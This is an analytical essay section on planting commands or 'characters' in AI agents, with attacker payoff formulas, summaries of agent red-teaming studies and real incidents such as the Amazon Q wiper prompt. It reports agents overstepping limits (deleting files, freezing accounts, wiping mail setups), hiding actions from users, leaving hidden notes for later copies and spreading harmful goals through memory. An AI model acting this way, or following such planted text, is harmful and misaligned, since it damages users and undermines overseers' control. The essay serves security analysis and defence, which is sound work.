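### When the victim runs the agent

A company's own agent may already have the passwords, files and permissions that an outsider would have to steal, which raises $p$, the probability that the agent gets to act.

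The victim also suffers most of the harm from off-target actions. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a researcher who asked Ash, an agent she didn't own, to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so, with her approval, it wiped its entire local mail set-up. She lost nothing, but the owner had to reinstall the mail server. The email was still in his online mailbox, so an attacker who needed it gone would have failed.

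Blame may also fall on someone other than the attacker. After the email incident, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the agent, its owner, the developers who gave it unrestricted access, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, and an attacker could benefit from this uncertainty.

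A hostile note in an agent's memory doesn't prove that somebody planted it, because agents sometimes write troubling notes by themselves. This may make an outsider's work harder for investigators to spot. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early version of Claude that left hidden notes for its later copies, and OpenAI models that wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their own work.

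All this lowers $L$, the attacker's loss from off-target actions, but not always to zero. A thief still loses if the agent's strange behaviour leads the company to discover the break-in before he has what he came for.

### Comparing a command with a character

Suppose a saboteur wants to shut down a company's ordering system, which is worth 100 to her. She would also get some satisfaction from other disruption, so $W$, the average value to her of the agent's other behaviour, is 60. Surprises do her no harm, and every option costs 5 to run. She can attack from outside with an obedient tool, or plant either a command or a character in the company's own agent.

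These numbers are only illustrative. The outside tool rarely gets in, so its $p$ is 0.05, while $p$ is 0.3 for either planted text. The command's fidelity is 0.8, slightly below the tool's 0.9, because the agent also follows its operator's instructions. The character's fidelity is 0.4, as in the earlier examples.

- Outside tool: $0.05 \times [0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 60] - 5 = -0.2$
- Planted command: $0.3 \times [0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 60] - 5 = 22.6$
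- Planted character: $0.3 \times [0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 60] - 5 = 17.8$

Most of her gain comes from getting inside the company's agent. Once inside, she still does better with the command than with the character, unless the character gets to act more often. The character breaks even with the command when its $p$ is about 0.36, and at 0.45 it would be worth 29.2 to her.

With $L$ at zero and equal running costs, the character is better when

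$$\frac{p_{\text{character}}}{p_{\text{command}}} > \frac{q_{\text{command}}V + (1-q_{\text{command}})W}{q_{\text{character}}V + (1-q_{\text{character}})W}$$

The right-hand side depends heavily on $W$:

| Attacker | $W$ | Payoff from the command | Payoff from the character | $p$ at which the character breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who needs one file | 0 | 19 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Saboteur who also values other disruption | 60 | 22.6 | 17.8 | 0.36 |
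| Attacker who would accept any damage | 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.30 |

A character would have to act twice as often as a command to satisfy the thief, but only about a fifth more often to satisfy the saboteur. Lasting longer or reaching more agents would help in much the same way, since either gives the character more chances to do harm.

A character might also suit someone who wants a company's staff to stop trusting their assistant. A company that finds a planted command can delete it and announce that it has fixed the problem, but nobody can be so sure of a fix if the assistant has been misleading people in a dozen different ways. Each kind of misbehaviour also gives the staff another chance to notice, though. They might discover the character as soon as a customer complains of being insulted, whereas a command that quietly forwards invoices might run for months.

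### Whether a harmful goal lasts

Das and colleagues tested whether a harmful goal could pass from one agent to a later one through stored notes. No outsider planted anything in their experiments. Each run had two stages:

1. The researchers gave an agent a misaligned system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator normally writes. They also gave it a task during which it couldn't carry out the harmful goal, perhaps because it lacked permission.
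2. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, inherited the first agent's notes. This time the harmful action was possible.

A run counted as a success only if the first agent wrote down the goal and the second carried it out. In one of the 20 scenarios, the second agent froze an innocent bank customer's account and reported him for fraud. In another, it deleted a team's only copy of its manuals. When the first agent had neutral instructions, the second never took the harmful action.

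The researchers used two kinds of misaligned prompt, which roughly correspond to a command and a character. One stated the harmful goal and the action to take. The other described only what the agent believed and cared about, without telling it to do anything harmful or leave notes.

| Share of runs that succeeded | Goal stated | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models together | 58% | 18% |
| Clearly harmful scenarios | 48% | 14% |
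| Scenarios harmful only in context | 68% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 13% |

Stating the goal made the chosen action about three times as likely, and that likelihood is what matters to a thief. The saboteur might also value other harm, but Das and colleagues counted only the chosen action. To serve her equally well, the character-like prompt would have to produce other useful disruption in about two-thirds of all runs, even if the stated goal never produced any.

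The second agent received notes about what to do, not the first agent's personality. So even the values-only prompt worked by getting the first agent to write something like a command. An attacker who plants a character may therefore end up with commands he didn't choose.

Some of these goals lasted a long time. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. Those sessions added many new notes in eight of the ten, and in five of those eight the harmful action remained nearly as common as before. The other three involved the most harmful goals in this test. In one of them, a later session of Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the instruction to copy the model to an outside computer as malicious and added a warning to the memory. Goals planted by a saboteur with modest aims might therefore last longer than those planted by someone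 who wants a catastrophe.

Replacing the model doesn't necessarily remove the goal. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the harmful action in two of eight runs when it had written the notes itself, but in all eight when it inherited them from Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The second agents were worse at judging when to act. They attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when they had the opportunity, but also in 32% of runs when the circumstances were wrong. When they succeeded, they hid the action from the user in 53% of cases, so the user could have seen it in the other 47%.

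Das and colleagues also tried two defences on 156 combinations of scenario and model. Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs. When another AI model checked each note before the agent could store it, the figure fell to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11%. Agents without the tool still wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, but the later agent often didn't find it.

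The checker caught clearly harmful goals more reliably than goals that were harmful only in context. This partly supports the idea that a character could get past a checker more often than a command, because a subtle change of attitude may look like an ordinary opinion. But the experiment did not compare a command and a character with the same goal.

The study shows that harmful goals can pass between agents this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because the researchers created the opportunities and searched for prompts that worked. They also put the misaligned text where an operator's instructions go. Text from an outsider would usually have less authority, so these rates are probably higher than an attacker would get by planting it somewhere else.

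### Whether a character spreads

A character might seem to have its biggest advantage in spreading, because an agent that believes in a cause could recruit others to it. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested this with two kinds of self-spreading text. One kind promoted an ideology, such as the supremacy of AI over people or a love of whales, and the other called for a specific action, such as deleting a user's files or saving an advert for a cryptocurrency.

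In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked ideologies through up to ten transfers between agents. The agents met in pairs and then lost their conversation history, so an ideology could survive only in their files. An automated search found a few versions that stayed mostly intact, but many others changed. For example, a message about the rights of AI systems became a promise to treat other minds seriously, and a belief in American dominance became a remark about the computer systems the agents ran on. The altered messages spread as well as the originals but no longer served the original cause.

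Suppose each transfer preserves the attacker's aim with a probability of 0.9. After ten transfers, the chance that the aim has survived is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The attacker would have a successful movement, but about two-thirds of its newest members would believe in something else.

The actions were much more stable. An agent that had picked up an action in the usual way passed it on in 55% of meetings, so each infected agent would need to meet about two others for the number of infected agents to grow. Some models still refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, and an action that would have stolen secrets failed to spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5.

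A planted character can still be useful to a saboteur who mainly wants disruption. In a second experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one started with an ideology. When the ideology was AI supremacy, agents running Gemini 3 Flash abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and discussed "purging" agents that hadn't joined. They rarely did anything more dangerous, but the project suffered.

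An ideology can cause this sort of disruption without being hostile. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted AI supremacy, but a team of Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale welfare, wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. Harmless ideas generally spread better than harmful ones, so a saboteur who only wants the work to stop may have more success planting a harmless obsession than a hostile character.

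A short warning about self-spreading ideas also made agents almost completely immune, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook, messages alone did not keep spreading, partly because unrelated posts diluted them. They also found several attempts to spread such ideas on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any was very successful.

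An attacker often doesn't need ideas that spread. If agents share a computer, controlling one of them may be enough to reach everything on it. On a public site, the attacker can post the same message many times. Spread is most useful when outsiders can reach only one agent and the agent with valuable permissions is several agents away. Companies may build more networks like that, but the experiments don't show how well a character would survive there, because their agents mostly started with little else to do and the researchers had developed the texts on two fairly susceptible models.

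### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

The email incident came from a two-week study in February 2026, in which 20 researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own email accounts, lasting memory and permission to run commands, and most could talk to one another.

The attack that most resembled planting a character used a "constitution", a set of rules that an outsider persuaded Ash to adopt and could later rewrite. Ash refused to act on the constitution's harmful rules about half the time. But the outsider kept changing the wording, sometimes in response to Ash's objections, and eventually got it to comply in every case. Ash removed people from the group's chat server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the constitution with another agent without being told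 to.

One of the rules had Ash talk like a pirate to certain users, but the harmful rules were specific orders, so the constitution was closer to a set of commands than a character. The outsider could change these commands at any time, much like someone controlling a botnet, whereas someone who plants a character and leaves can't correct it.

Two other attacks used direct orders. In one, an outsider who posed as Ash's owner got it to delete its memory and personality files, change its name and give away administrative control. In the other, an attacker ordered Ash to send its whole mailing list a false accusation that a named man was planning violence, and it did. Both attackers succeeded without giving Ash a hostile motive.

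The agents resisted other attacks. One refused to broadcast instructions for stealing data from other agents, and it wouldn't give forbidden technical advice when asked to play cartoon characters. Warnings can also spread between agents. An agent running Claude warned a second one about a researcher's suspicious requests, and the second agreed to be more careful, though the researchers couldn't find the new policy in its memory.

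Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to measure how often attacks work. A single success was enough to establish a weakness, and they didn't record every failure. They also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on. A more carefully protected agent might have refused more often.

### What people have planted so far

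In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its programming assistant Amazon Q that contained text a hacker had added. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the text instructed the assistant to return a computer to a "near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. The text specified a result and gave the assistant no hostile personality, so it was a command.

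SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the hacker claimed to have gained access on 13 July and that the altered version came out on 17 July. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, although that figure doesn't show how many received the altered version. Fortune (2025) reports that the altered version was available for two days.

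It did no known damage. PC Gamer quotes Amazon as saying that a syntax error stopped the code from running. The hacker told reporters that it was "a wiper that purposely doesn't work", according to Red Hot Cyber, and described it as a warning. Both accounts could be true if the error was deliberate, but the hacker had an obvious reason to claim afterwards that the code was harmless.

The hacker said the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and see whether the company would admit the problem. Tom's Hardware reports that by 18 July Amazon had removed the text and tightened its rules for outside contributions. AWS published its public bulletin, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), on 23 July. The journalist McLaughlin wrote that if this had been a test of openness, Amazon had failed it, so the blame fell on the company, as the hacker apparently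 wanted.

If the hacker's account is true, the attack was meant to embarrass the company without deleting programmers' work, which would have hurt people the hacker had no quarrel with. That required precision, and a misaligned character might have deleted something anyway. If the hacker was lying and meant to cause damage, they still planted a command rather than a misaligned character.

Security researchers' demonstrations also mostly use commands. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay on Schneier on Security, describes one that made an assistant secretly stream video of its user and another that made an email assistant copy private data into messages that spread the attack. The second used role-play, but only to get the assistant to follow its instructions. The essay also mentions agents tricked into selling cars for a dollar or sending cryptocurrency to an attacker. Each attack had a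 specific result that an agent with its own aims might not have produced.

Microsoft's Tay is probably the nearest thing to a real planted character, since its users taught it some hateful opinions and also gave it messages to repeat.

| Case | Setting | What outsiders planted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Public chatbot | Commands and some learned attitudes | Offensive tweets until Microsoft took it offline |
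| Amazon Q, 2025 | Public software | Command | Reached the public but did not run |
| Secret video stream | Research demonstration | Command | Streamed video of the user |
| Email worm | Research demonstration | Command with role-play | Spread and leaked private data |
| Ash's constitution, 2026 | Research study | Changeable commands and a few mannerisms | Harmful actions, after some refusals |
| False accusation, 2026 | Research study | Command | Sent to the agent's contacts |

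Few of these are real attacks, and the record may overrepresent commands because it is much easier to show that an assistant streamed a video than to prove that its personality has changed. A company whose assistant became spiteful might also blame the model and replace it without looking for planted text. That outcome would suit an attacker who wanted to damage trust in the assistant.
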